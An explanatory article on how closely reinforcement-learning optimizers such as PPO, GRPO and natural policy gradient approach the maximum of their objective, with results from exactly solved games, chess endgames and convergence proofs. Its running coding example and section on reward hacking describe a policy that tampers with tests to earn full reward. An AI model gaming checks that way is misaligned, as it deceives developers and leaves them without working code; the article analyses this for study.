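# How close practical reinforcement learning optimizers get to the maximum of their objective

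## What would it mean for an RL algorithm to reach the argmax?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behavior to make high rewards more frequent. Engineers first applied RL to control problems and games, and now also use it in the later stages of building language models. Textbooks usually define the problem RL tries to solve as maximizing reward. In practice, a training run stops after a finite number of updates, each based on a limited batch of samples, so the resulting model may score well below the best possible score. How far below depends first on how "best" is defined.

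### Policies, returns and the argmax

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training language models, sets out the standard formalism. At each step the program, or agent, is in some state s, and its policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action a in that state. The environment then returns a reward and a new state. A trajectory is a full sequence of states and actions. The expected return J(π) is the average total reward over the policy's trajectories, often with a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Lambert's simplest case is a thermostat that earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. Its policy determines when to switch the heater on, and J measures how much of the time the room stays in that range.

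The argmax is the policy, or set of policies, with the highest J. When there are finitely many states and actions, at least one such policy is best from every starting state. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) credits this theorem to Bellman and Dreyfus.

The formalism is usually simpler for language models. The prompt is the state, the whole answer is the action, and the reward is a single score for the answer. In this basic setup the answer does not determine the next prompt, so there are no transitions to model and no reason to discount. J is then the average score of the model's answers over the training prompts.

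In a hypothetical coding task, a language model gets a reward of 1 if the automated tests pass and 0 if they fail. The only actions in this example are the following three kinds of answer.

| Kind of answer | Mean reward | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Careless solution | 0.3 | 0.6999 |
| Tampering with the tests | 1.0 | 0.0001 |

The starting policy has an expected return of about 0.39. A policy that always wrote honest solutions would get 0.6. The argmax is to tamper every time, which gives a return of 1.0, and any honest answer lowers the average.

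### How the algorithms climb

Nobody can search through every setting of a network with billions of parameters, so practical algorithms climb J step by step. Policy-gradient methods do this with an estimate of the slope of J with respect to the parameters θ:

∇J(θ) = E[ A(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s) ]

The advantage A(s, a) is how much better action a does than the policy's average in state s. The other factor, ∇ log π(a | s), is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely. The algorithm samples some answers, scores them, and raises the probability of those that beat the average and lowers the probability of the rest, in proportion to the margin. Lambert's derivation shows why the formula needs no model of the environment. The log-probability of a trajectory is a sum of terms for the starting state, the policy's choices and the environment's transitions. Only the policy's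 terms depend on θ, so the others have zero gradient.

In the coding example, the advantages at the start are about +0.21 for an honest answer, −0.09 for a careless one and +0.61 for tampering. Tampering has the largest advantage, but the formula averages over answers the policy produces, and only one in ten thousand of those involves tampering.

The plain method uses each batch of samples for one update, while Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), reuses it for several. To limit how far this reuse moves the policy, PPO computes r, an action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old policy that generated the batch. It then maximizes the average of min(r·A, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A), where A is the advantage and ε is typically 0.2. With that setting, a sample stops contributing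 to the update once an action with positive advantage is 1.2 times as likely as before, or one with negative advantage is 0.8 times as likely. A second network, the value function, estimates the average performance needed to calculate the advantage. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no clipping or penalty. The negative average was mostly due to a collapse on one task.

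*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematical language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which keeps the clipping and drops the value network. For each question, GRPO samples a group of answers, 64 in that paper. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four of ten coding answers pass, each passing answer gets an advantage of about +1.22 and each failing one about −0.82. Every token (word fragment) in an answer receives the same advantage. The original version also adds a penalty, with weight 0.04, on the policy's KL divergence from a reference policy, which is normally the model before RL. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

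### Four targets

A claim that an algorithm gets close to the argmax is incomplete unless it names the objective. A typical training run has four candidate objectives, and in the coding example each has a different maximum.

| Target | In the coding example | What maximizes it |
|---|---|---|
| What the designers want | Working code, written in good faith | Always honest |
| The reward as coded | The tests pass | Always tamper |
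| The reward with penalties | The tests pass, minus a charge for leaving the starting policy | A mixture that depends on the size of the charge |
| The surrogate at each step | A clipped score on the current batch | A policy slightly different from the current one |

Reward hacking concerns the gap between what designers want and the reward they code. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) says that a learned or hand-written reward is often only a proxy for what the designer intends, and warns that optimizing the proxy alone can leave the true reward lower than it was at the start. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. They proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions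 can be unhackable only if one of them is constant.

The coding reward is hackable, since moving from "always honest" to "always tamper" raises the score from 0.6 to 1.0 and leaves the designers with nothing. But the theorem covers which pairs of policies exist, not which policy a training run will find. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects on these grounds that knowing a proxy is hackable does not settle whether the trained policy does well or badly. A run that stopped at "always honest" would fall 0.4 short of the maximum coding reward but be perfect for the designers. When a reward is hackable, safety therefore also depends on how strong the optimizer is.

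When people speak of maximizing reward, they normally mean the coded reward. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), a survey, derives PPO, GRPO and their descendants from the same J, and classifies each method by whether it modifies the probabilities of trajectories or their rewards. Some of these modifications change the function that the algorithm optimizes, so the methods may not share a maximum.

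Penalties explicitly make the objective differ from the coded reward. Lambert gives the usual objective in training from human feedback as expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. By design, a perfect optimizer of that objective would generally still fall short of the maximum coded reward. Lambert also reports that KL penalties have become less common in training for reasoning, where many implementations switch them off, but other penalties may remain. For example, *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (Punjwani and Goldblum, 2026) used DAPO, a GRPO variant that subtracts up to one point from the reward as an answer approaches the length limit.

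The software differentiates the surrogate, which is useful only near the old policy. PPO's clipped objective matches the unclipped one only to first order around that policy, and the two diverge as the new policy moves away. For the first update on a simulated hopping robot, Schulman and colleagues plotted the surrogate along the direction of the update and found that it peaked at a KL divergence of only about 0.02 from the old policy. Maximizing the surrogate is therefore very weak evidence that the policy maximizes J. Whether it does depends on where a long series of such updates leads.

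GRPO's surrogate differs from J in another way. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, showed that when rewards are 0 or 1 and neither clipping nor the KL penalty is active, GRPO performs gradient ascent on 2·arcsin(√ρ) rather than ρ, where ρ is the probability of success on a problem. Both functions are highest at ρ = 1, so the difference hardly matters on a single problem. It can matter when many problems share one network, because the slope of the arcsine function, 1/√(ρ(1−ρ)), is about five times larger at a success rate of 1% than at 50%. If the problems compete, the best compromise for GRPO need not be the best for average reward. The sampled surrogate can also be flat where J is not. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that when all or none of the answers in a group succeed, every advantage is zero and only the KL term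 yields a gradient.

### Splitting the gap

The suboptimality gap is J(best policy) minus J(trained policy), with both values under the same objective. On its own the number gives no hint of what went wrong. Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, compares the agent to a person learning to build houses. The builder may never hit on a good design, or may have built a few good houses and be unable to repeat them. Berseth separates these cases by placing a third value between the two, that of the best experience the agent generated during training:

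J(best policy) − J(trained policy) = exploration gap + learning gap

exploration gap = J(best policy) − J(best sampled behavior)

learning gap = J(best sampled behavior) − J(trained policy)

Suppose the coding model never samples tampering and ends up honest 90% of the time and careless 10%. Its return is 0.57, so the total gap is 0.43. The best behavior in its data was the honest solution, worth 0.6, so the exploration gap is 0.40 and the learning gap is 0.03. A short run could realistically go this way, because a thousand answers from the starting policy have about a 90% chance of containing no tampering.

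Now suppose that tampering turned up once and training still ended at the same policy. The total shortfall is still 0.43, but all of it is now learning gap. The split depends on the whole run, including the sampled data, so a single lucky sample can move most of the shortfall from the exploration gap to the learning gap. The split is still useful because the two gaps have different remedies. Better optimization cannot close an exploration gap, because RL with automatically checked rewards "can only reinforce what the model samples", as Punjwani and Goldblum put it. Wider sampling alone will not fix a failure to learn from good samples.

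In a deterministic environment, Berseth measures the middle value by the best trajectory ever recorded, since replaying its actions reproduces its score. In a random environment, Berseth uses the average of the top 5% of trajectories, which luck can inflate. If honest answers in the coding example pass or fail by chance, the top 5% of answers from an always-honest model all score 1.0, and the measured learning gap is 0.4 even though the samples contained nothing better to learn. Berseth acknowledges that the estimate may be too high, and found that the gap persisted when checked on deterministic games. Berseth found the best experience to be two to three times better than the trained policy's performance.

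A network's limited capacity can add to the gap. Agarwal and colleagues distinguish complete policy classes, which can represent every policy, from restricted ones, which may not contain the optimum. A neural network of fixed size generally defines a restricted class, so training can at best find the best policy in that class. A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so there may be no setting that is best on all prompts. Under Berseth's split, this shortfall is part of the learning gap whenever the good behavior appeared in the samples.

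Even with a complete class, an algorithm may be unable to reach the argmax exactly. Networks usually turn their outputs into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives every action a probability above zero as long as the parameters are finite. Agarwal and colleagues note that such a policy attains a deterministic optimum only as its parameters go to infinity. In the coding example, a softmax policy could tamper 99.99% of the time, but not 100%. In practice, reaching the argmax has to mean coming within a small tolerance of its value.

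A policy can also score close to the maximum while behaving nothing like the policy that attains it. If the pass rate of honest solutions in the example rose from 0.6 to 0.98, "always honest" would come within 0.02 of the maximum but share no actions with the optimal policy. A high score is also not enough to tell whether a model is aiming at reward or doing something else that happens to earn it.

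With real language models, the reward leaves far more unconstrained because it covers only a small part of what the model knows and does. Punjwani and Goldblum observe that a model trained on mathematics problems could forget most of Wikipedia and still achieve high reward. They saw a milder version of this when they added a bonus for novel solutions directly to the reward. The model did only slightly worse at mathematics than with ordinary training, but it scored lower than the starting model on tests of general capabilities.

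## How close do trained agents come when the optimum is known?

Calculating a suboptimality gap requires the value of the best possible policy, which is unknown for most tasks. Convergence theorems cover what idealized algorithms reach in the limit, but not how close a real network gets in a finite run. Direct measurements come mostly from games small enough to solve exactly. Berseth's alternative is to compare an agent with its own best experience.

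### 155 games with exact solutions

*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) introduced BRIDGE, a dataset of 155 environments from three standard test suites: 67 Atari games, 55 levels from Procgen (a collection of computer-generated video games) and 33 MiniGrid puzzles, in which an agent moves around a small grid. All are deterministic, so an action in a given state always has the same result. Some have tens of millions of states. For each environment, a program visited every state and recorded the reward and the next state for every action. Working backward through this table from the last step gives the exact value of the best policy.

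The team then ran PPO and DQN (Deep Q-Network) for five million steps each in every environment. DQN learns to predict the future reward of each action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 of the 155 environments (61%), DQN in 117 (75%), and at least one of the two in 119. Only an exact optimum counts as success, so PPO's 60 failures may include runs that fell 1% short as well as runs that learned nothing.

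PPO's successes were surprisingly closely linked to random play. For each action, Laidlaw and colleagues computed the expected total reward from taking it now and choosing all later actions uniformly at random, which is the action's Q-value under the random policy. In 104 of the environments, always taking the action with the highest Q-value was already optimal.

| Is it optimal to be greedy on random play's Q-values? | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not | Success rate |
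|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 24 | 77% |
| No | 15 | 36 | 29% |

A plausible explanation is that PPO starts from a nearly random policy, so its first advantage estimates rank actions by how well they turn out when the rest of the episode is close to random. If that ranking is correct, the earliest updates move the policy toward the optimum. But the ranking can be badly wrong. For example, a narrow ledge leading to a large reward may be the best route for a careful player but the worst for a random one, so the agent learns from its early updates to avoid the ledge.

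### GORP and the effective horizon

Laidlaw and colleagues built a simple algorithm on this property, called Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP). It assembles a plan one action at a time, using two settings, a lookahead k and a number of trials m:

1. List every possible sequence of the next k actions.
2. For each sequence, play m episodes that begin with the actions chosen so far, continue with the sequence and finish with random actions.
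3. Average the m returns for each sequence and pick the sequence with the highest average.
4. Add its first action to the plan, move on one step and repeat.

With k = 1 and enough trials, GORP solves any environment where acting greedily on the random policy's Q-values is optimal. With a larger k, it can solve environments where acting greedily on those values is suboptimal but a few steps of exhaustive planning correct the error.

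If there are A actions and an episode lasts T steps, GORP uses T² · A^k · m steps, or T² · A^H with H = k + log_A(m). The effective horizon is the smallest H that gives GORP at least an even chance of returning an optimal policy. In the worst case, any algorithm may need roughly T · A^T / 2 steps, because only one of the A^T possible action sequences may lead to the reward. The effective horizon replaces the full episode length in the exponent.

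In a task with two actions and ten steps, if only one of the 1,024 possible sequences earns a point, a correct first action followed by random play succeeds once in 512 episodes on average. GORP then needs hundreds of trials to tell the two actions apart, and the effective horizon is about as long as the episode. If every correct action instead earns a point until the first mistake, a correct first action followed by random play earns almost two points on average and a wrong one earns zero, so a few trials are enough. Paying out all the points at the end of the episode would leave these averages unchanged, so a long delay before the reward does not by itself make a task hard for this kind of learner.

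Laidlaw and colleagues calculated an effective horizon of at most 10.2 for the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions in BRIDGE. The effective horizon gives an estimate of about 180 million training steps, compared with about 10^25 from the worst-case formula. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million. The effective-horizon estimate is still more than a hundred times too high, but it is far closer than the worst-case estimate, which is too high to be useful.

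Across the environments that PPO solved, the estimate had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number of steps PPO took. By comparison, DQN's step counts had a correlation of 0.77 with PPO's. The estimate was typically off by a factor of about 30. With the best cutoff, it correctly predicted whether PPO would solve an environment 86% of the time, whereas guessing "solved" every time would be right for 61%. The estimate was less accurate at predicting the effect of changes to the reward. Across 77 versions of the MiniGrid puzzles with extra intermediate rewards, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in training time was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN.

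These results suggest that PPO reaches the optimum mainly when it is easy to find from random play. Even in the 15 environments where PPO succeeded without the greedy property, a few steps of lookahead on the random policy's values would have been enough to find the optimum. PPO's 61% success rate is therefore poor evidence that it can find optima that require long sequences of unrewarding actions.

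GORP also differs from PPO in that it tries every action equally often, while PPO samples actions according to its current policy. This makes little difference in these games, which have 3 to 18 actions and a nearly random starting policy, but it would matter a lot in the coding example, where the starting policy almost never tampers.

BRIDGE's episodes last only 10 to 200 steps, partly because Laidlaw and colleagues cut some games short to keep the tables manageable. Each environment is deterministic with a fixed start, so an agent can play optimally by repeating a memorized list of actions, without being able to handle unfamiliar situations. The team also compared the algorithms on deterministic, full-length versions of seven Atari games, where GORP outscored both PPO and DQN in two games and at least one of them in three more. This extends the link between deep RL and random play to longer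 games, but it doesn't measure the distance from the optimum, which is unknown for games of that length.

### Agents that fall short of their own best episodes

Berseth's comparison of trained policies with their best experience does not need a known optimum, so it can cover full-length games. The top-5% estimate has two versions. One averages the best 5% of all episodes from training, which is a demanding standard because the agent may have discarded those episodes long ago. The other averages the best 5% of recent episodes, which for DQN means those in the replay buffer, a store of past experience that it repeatedly draws on for training. A shortfall against recent episodes is harder to excuse because the agent still has the data.

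The gap varied greatly between environments. PPO had almost no gap on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that common algorithms now handle easily. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game known for difficult exploration, the learned policy scored near zero on average even though the agent regularly produced much better episodes. DQN had large gaps on several other games, including Breakout and Asterix. Berseth reports that longer training did not shrink the gap on these harder games.

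To combine games with different scoring, Berseth divides the gap by the distance between the best experience and the initial policy:

normalized gap = (best experience − trained policy) / (best experience − initial policy)

A value of 0 means that the trained policy matches its best experience, and 1 means that it is no better than at the start. On Atari-5, a set of five games chosen to represent the full Atari benchmark, PPO and DQN had values of about 0.68, so training had closed only about a third of the gap between the starting policy and the agents' own best experience. DQN had the higher average score, but PPO had the smaller gap to its recent best episodes. Berseth concludes that better exploration would help PPO more than DQN.

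Berseth then added an exploration bonus called random network distillation, which rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. Returns rose for both algorithms, but the best episodes improved by more than the policies did, so the gap widened. The gap also grew when an 18-layer network replaced the usual three-layer one on two Atari games, and when Berseth increased the number of layers on HalfCheetah. Berseth attributes both results to optimization problems, which may be caused by loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn as training goes on. Some of the wider gap in the exploration experiment may also arise because an agent with a novelty bonus is no longer maximizing the game score alone.

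Luck in the top-5% estimate could also account for much of the gap. If a fixed policy's episode scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of half the mean, the top 5% of its episodes will average about twice the mean. If the scores are exponentially distributed, with a long tail of high values, the top 5% will average about four times the mean. Noise of this size could produce Berseth's headline factor of two to three even if the policy had no room to improve.

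Berseth's best answer to this objection comes from deterministic versions of Space Invaders and Breakout in MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. In both games, the best recorded sequence of actions scored higher than the top-5% average, which was higher than the trained policy's score. Because the games are deterministic, replaying that sequence gives the same score. The top-5% estimate was therefore, if anything, too low in these games.

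Some of the gap came from exploration, because DQN occasionally takes a random action, which can ruin a good run. When Berseth turned off these random actions in Breakout, the policy came close to its top-5% average, so it had learned more than was apparent from its training scores. In Space Invaders, a large gap from the best sequence remained.

The results from deterministic games therefore show that agents can fail to reproduce good behavior they have found, but not how much of the gap is luck in environments with random outcomes, where the factor of two to three may be too high. One could estimate the share due to luck by freezing a trained policy, running it for many episodes and measuring the top 5% of its scores. Only the part of the gap above that level would be a failure to learn.

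### Chess endgames

Chess remains unsolved, but tablebases list the outcome of every position with seven or fewer pieces under perfect play. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used them to evaluate Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. Its policy network suggests moves, and a tree search explores the likely continuations. The network learns by imitating the moves the search prefers in games the program plays against itself. This method differs from PPO, but it also produces a policy that can be compared with the optimum.

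Haque and colleagues counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. They tested a weak network from early in training and a much stronger one from later in the same series, each with and without a search of 400 simulations per move. Their six four-piece endgames contain 20.6 million positions in total.

| Player | Mistakes | Share of positions |
|---|---|---|
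| Weak network alone | 2,061,880 | 10.0% |
| Weak network with search | 171,936 | 0.83% |
| Strong network alone | 47,581 | 0.23% |
| Strong network with search | 714 | 0.003% |

Further training made the network more than forty times as accurate without search, and adding search removed nearly all the remaining mistakes. But the strong network still made mistakes more often in some rare kinds of position. In endgames with a queen against a rook, only 3.4% of positions are draws, and the network went wrong in 2% of these, compared with 0.15% of wins. It also tended to make more mistakes in positions whose distance from checkmate was uncommon. Lack of practice would explain this pattern, but Haque and colleagues left counting how often such positions came up in training to future work.

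*Impartial Games* (2022) describes a more striking error in a chess position built to work like Nim, a game in which players remove counters from heaps and the winning move is known. Leela's policy network gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50.4%. Its value network correctly favored the winning move, so search could correct the error. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) reports similar behavior from AlphaZero, which played optimally with search but did considerably worse when it sampled moves directly from its policy network. Much of the near-perfect play of such programs therefore comes from search during the game, and their learned policies are further from the optimum than their results suggest.

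### PPO in games with hidden information

The most precise measurements of PPO's shortfall come from two-player games in which each player lacks some information. Good play in these games is usually partly random, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a predictable player can be beaten. The target is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies such that neither player can gain by changing only their own. Exploitability measures how far a pair of policies is from equilibrium. It is the average of what each player would gain by switching to the best possible reply while the opponent's policy stays fixed. Each player's gain is their suboptimality gap against that opponent, and the average is zero at an equilibrium.

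*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) introduces software that computes exploitability exactly for five games, each with millions of distinguishable situations. Over 7,000 training runs, PPO and two close relatives matched or beat four algorithms designed for such games. Many researchers had believed that ordinary policy-gradient methods like these fail there. The three methods did best on average with an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping choices spread out, weighted between 0.05 and 0.2. Popular software libraries set this weight between 0 and 0.01 for PPO, so poor settings may partly explain earlier failures.

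PPO did better than rival deep-learning methods but still fell well short of equilibrium. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) trained tuned versions of PPO on three of these games, with about four million self-play games per run. In the table, a win is worth +1 and a loss −1. The last column gives Rudolph and colleagues' results for a conventional solver, which stores a separate strategy for every situation and works through the whole game repeatedly.

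| Game | PPO | Fan and Farina's variant | Conventional solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt Dark Hex (3×3) | 0.138 | 0.079 | 0.001 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.120 | 0.090 | 0.0004 |
| Liar's Dice (two five-sided dice each) | 0.111 | 0.092 | not reported |

Liar's Dice has no draws, so an exploitability of 0.111 means a perfect opponent would win about 56% of games against PPO. That is respectable play, but in the other two games PPO was more than a hundred times as exploitable as the solver. These figures also depend on when training stops, since exploitability was still falling after ten million steps in preliminary experiments by Rudolph and colleagues.

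Fan and Farina attribute part of the shortfall to noise in PPO's advantage estimates, which depend partly on the actions sampled later in the game. In ordinary single-player tasks this noise tends to fade as the policy settles on definite choices, but it persists in these games because an equilibrium policy has to stay random. Their variant keeps PPO's clipped objective but averages over all possible later actions, weighted by their probabilities, instead of relying on the sampled ones. With the same policy network, it reaches lower exploitability than PPO, so the network's capacity cannot explain all of PPO's shortfall.

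Settings mattered about as much as the algorithm, so any single figure for PPO's gap applies to only one configuration. When Fan and Farina widened PPO's clipping range from 0.02 to the commonly used 0.2, its exploitability in Abrupt Dark Hex rose from 0.123 to 0.209.

### Comparing the yardsticks

| Yardstick | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| BRIDGE | Whether a run reached the exact optimum | The size of a shortfall, and any long or random task |
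| Best experience | How far a policy falls below behavior it has already sampled | Better behavior that it never sampled |
| Endgame tablebases | The share of positions with a mistake | How often those positions arise in play |
| Exploitability | The exact gain available to a perfect opponent | Performance against ordinary opponents |

An agent can do well by one of these measures and badly by another. PPO's small gap on HalfCheetah shows that it reproduces the best running it has found, but there might be a much faster gait that it never tried. Conversely, a run that counts as a failure in BRIDGE could be within a fraction of a percent of the optimum.

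Combining the first two yardsticks would remove some of this ambiguity. The environments in BRIDGE are deterministic and their optimum is known, so the best trajectory from each failed run could be used to split that run's shortfall exactly into an exploration gap and a learning gap. This is not possible for language models, because nobody can list every possible answer and find the best. Comparing a model with the best sampled answers is still possible, but leaves the exploration gap unmeasured.

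## Is policy gradient guaranteed to find the best policy?

In the BRIDGE games, PPO missed the optimum in 60 of 155 environments after five million steps. Mathematicians have proved that simplified versions of policy gradient find the optimum given enough time, but that time can exceed any realistic training run.

Most of the proofs concern tabular softmax policies, which have a separate parameter θ(s, a), called a logit, for every action in every state. The probability of an action in a state is proportional to e^θ(s, a). Learning about one state does not directly change the logits of any other state. Neural networks differ in an important way because they share parameters across states.

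### The guarantee with exact gradients

Gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum, and J has a complicated enough shape, even for tabular policies, that the standard theorems for ruling this out do not apply. Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless proved that plain policy gradient converges to the optimal value from every state if three conditions hold:

- The algorithm uses the exact gradient, which averages over all possible trajectories instead of a sample.
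- The learning rate, or step size, is at most (1−γ)³/8, where γ is the discount factor.
- Episodes have some chance of starting in every state.

The condition on starting states comes from the form of the gradient:

∂J/∂θ(s, a) = d(s) · π(a | s) · A(s, a) / (1−γ)

Here d(s) is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state s. If the policy rarely visits a state, the logits there barely move, however bad its choices are. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a chain of H + 2 states, each with four actions, and a reward only at the far end. The policy's parameters in this example are the action probabilities themselves. If the action leading forward has a probability below 1/4 in every state, then for long chains the gradient's norm is at most (1/3)^(H/4). With H = 600, this is less than 10⁻⁷¹, although the policy's value is at least 75 below the optimum. Ordinary computer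 arithmetic keeps about sixteen digits, so adding such a gradient to a probability of 0.2 would leave it unchanged.

Whether plain policy gradient still converges when some states are never starting points was left open. In the basic setup for language models, the prompt is the state, so training on every prompt makes every state a starting point. If each token counts as a separate action, every partial answer is also a state, and training that always starts from the prompt never starts from those states.

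The theorem also gives no rate of convergence. Agarwal and colleagues conjectured that the number of iterations the method needs could grow exponentially with quantities such as the number of states. They obtained a polynomial bound only after adding a penalty that grows without limit as the probability of any action approaches zero.

### How long two actions take

The slowness is already visible in a problem with one state and two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0. If p is the probability of the better action, then J = p. The derivative of J is p(1−p) with respect to the better action's logit and −p(1−p) with respect to the other one. Let time t be the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates, and let the updates be very small. The difference z between the two logits then grows at a rate of 2p(1−p). Since p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), its derivative with respect to z is p(1−p), and multiplying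 the two rates gives:

dp/dt = 2p²(1−p)²

A rare action therefore suffers twice. Its logit moves slowly because the gradient is proportional to its probability, and a given change in the logit has little effect on a probability close to zero. Integrating gives the time needed to go from p₀ to p₁:

t = ½[F(p₁) − F(p₀)], where F(p) = 1/(1−p) − 1/p + 2 ln(p/(1−p))

Natural policy gradient removes one of these problems by rescaling the gradient according to how strongly each parameter affects the policy's probabilities. For a tabular softmax policy with exact gradients, the rescaling cancels d(s) and π(a | s), so each logit changes in proportion to its action's advantage alone. In the two-action problem, z then grows at a rate of 1 and dp/dt = p(1−p), a simple case of the replicator equation. The time needed to raise p from one value to another is the change in ln(p/(1−p)).

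| Change in p | Plain policy gradient | Natural policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 to 0.5 | 54 | 4.6 |
| 0.001 to 0.5 | 506 | 6.9 |
| 0.5 to 0.999 | 506 | 6.9 |
| 0.5 to 0.9999 | 5,009 | 9.2 |

With a learning rate of 0.01, 506 time units correspond to about 50,600 updates. For small p, making the better action ten times rarer at the start makes the plain method take almost ten times as long, but adds only about 2.3 units to the time the natural method takes.

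Plain policy gradient is as slow near p = 1 as it is near p = 0. When p is close to 1, the remaining probability q = 1−p obeys dq/dt ≈ −2q², so q ≈ 1/(2t), and each tenfold reduction in the error takes ten times as long as the one before. For any number of actions, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, give a lower bound of Δ²/(6t) on the suboptimality gap once t is large enough. Here t counts updates and Δ is the difference in reward between the best action and the runner-up. With natural policy gradient, the gap shrinks exponentially.

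The slow finish reduces reward only slightly. Starting from even odds, the plain method comes within 0.01 of the maximum after 54 time units. A slow start is much more serious, because the policy gets almost no reward during that time.

### Plateaus

A third action can make the wait far longer. In the coding example, tampering earns 1.0 and honest solutions earn 0.6, but tampering initially makes up only one in ten thousand answers. Suppose that each kind of answer has its own logit and that the algorithm follows the exact gradient, so there is no sampling noise.

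Honest solutions reach a probability of 99% after about 190 time units. Tampering is so rare that its logit has hardly moved by then, while the logit for honest solutions has risen, which pushes the probability of tampering down to about 20 in a million. That probability keeps falling as the last careless answers disappear, to about 0.4 in a million. It then starts to rise because tampering has the larger advantage, and tampering overtakes honest solutions after about 6.6 million time units. With natural policy gradient, this would take about 20 time units.

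The return stays close to 0.6 for nearly all of those 6.6 million units, a stretch called a plateau. The gradient is tiny but not zero, and the policy will eventually leave. Anyone watching the reward curve during this plateau would reasonably conclude that training had finished.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, proved that delays of this kind can compound. Their environment is built around a chain of states with at most three actions each. The best action leads along the chain toward a final reward of about 1. A second action ends the episode with a reward of about 0.5. A third also gives a reward of about 0.5, but has a small chance of sending the agent two places along the chain instead of ending the episode.

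At the start, the policy chooses at random. Continuing along the chain is then worth less than half a point, because the agent will probably make a wrong choice later. The gradient therefore lowers the probability of the best action in each state until the policy has nearly learned the correct choice in the state two places closer to the final reward. By then the best action is rare, and its probability recovers slowly for the same reason as in the two-action problem.

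Li and colleagues show that, up to constants, the time each state needs is at least the 1.5th power of the time needed two places nearer the reward. If one state takes 1,000 updates, the next in this sequence takes about 32,000, then 5.6 million, then 13 billion. For an environment with |S| states and learning rate η, the number of updates needed to bring the average gap down to 0.07 is at least:

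(c₁/η) · |S|^(2^(c₂/(1−γ)))

Rewards matter over a horizon of roughly 1/(1−γ) steps, and the bound is doubly exponential in that horizon. It holds with exact gradients, a uniform initial policy and episodes that are equally likely to start in any state, so poor coverage of the states cannot explain the delay. But the constants c₁ and c₂ are unspecified, so the formula does not predict the training time for any particular task.

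The chain built by Li and colleagues is also a worst case, and ordinary tasks may be different. In most BRIDGE environments, the actions that look best under random play are optimal, whereas in the chain random play wrongly favors leaving early. PPO succeeds much less often in the remaining BRIDGE environments, which suggests that misleading early advantages are a problem in practice too, though a far less severe one than in the chain.

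Natural policy gradient avoids the compounding. Agarwal and colleagues proved that it needs at most 2/((1−γ)²ε) iterations to come within ε of the optimum, regardless of the number of states or actions. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) gives a lower bound for tasks with H steps and A actions. With a uniform initial policy and a step size of 1/H, the worst case grows in proportion to H² log(A)/ε. Both bounds are polynomial in the horizon. Li and colleagues see this contrast as a reason for the practical success of PPO, which grew out of natural policy gradient. However, the comparison assumes exact gradients, which no practical algorithm has.

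### What speed costs when gradients come from samples

An algorithm that uses sampled gradients learns only about the actions it tries. Mei and colleagues studied this in bandits, which are problems with a single state and a set of actions. At each step, the algorithm samples one action and divides the reward by that action's probability, which makes the estimated reward of every action correct on average. They assumed positive rewards without noise, so that only the sampling of actions could cause a failure.

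Under these conditions, plain policy gradient still converges to the best action, but natural policy gradient has a positive probability of settling permanently on a worse one. Each time natural policy gradient samples an action, it raises that action's logit by at least a fixed amount, so sampling a worse action several times by chance can make it increasingly likely to be sampled again.

Suppose two actions have rewards of 1 and 0.5, with equal starting probabilities and a learning rate of 1. If natural policy gradient samples the worse action first, that action's probability rises from 50% to 73%. A second such sample raises it to 84%, and a third to 91%. The probability of sampling the worse action every time is the product of this endless sequence of probabilities, about 0.24, so in roughly a quarter of runs the algorithm would never try the better action.

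To generalize from such cases, Mei and colleagues define an algorithm's committal rate, which measures how quickly the algorithm would concentrate probability on an action if it sampled that action at every step. The rate is the largest α for which the total probability of all other actions shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^α, where t is the number of steps. It is 1 for plain policy gradient and infinite for natural policy gradient, under which the other actions' probability shrinks exponentially.

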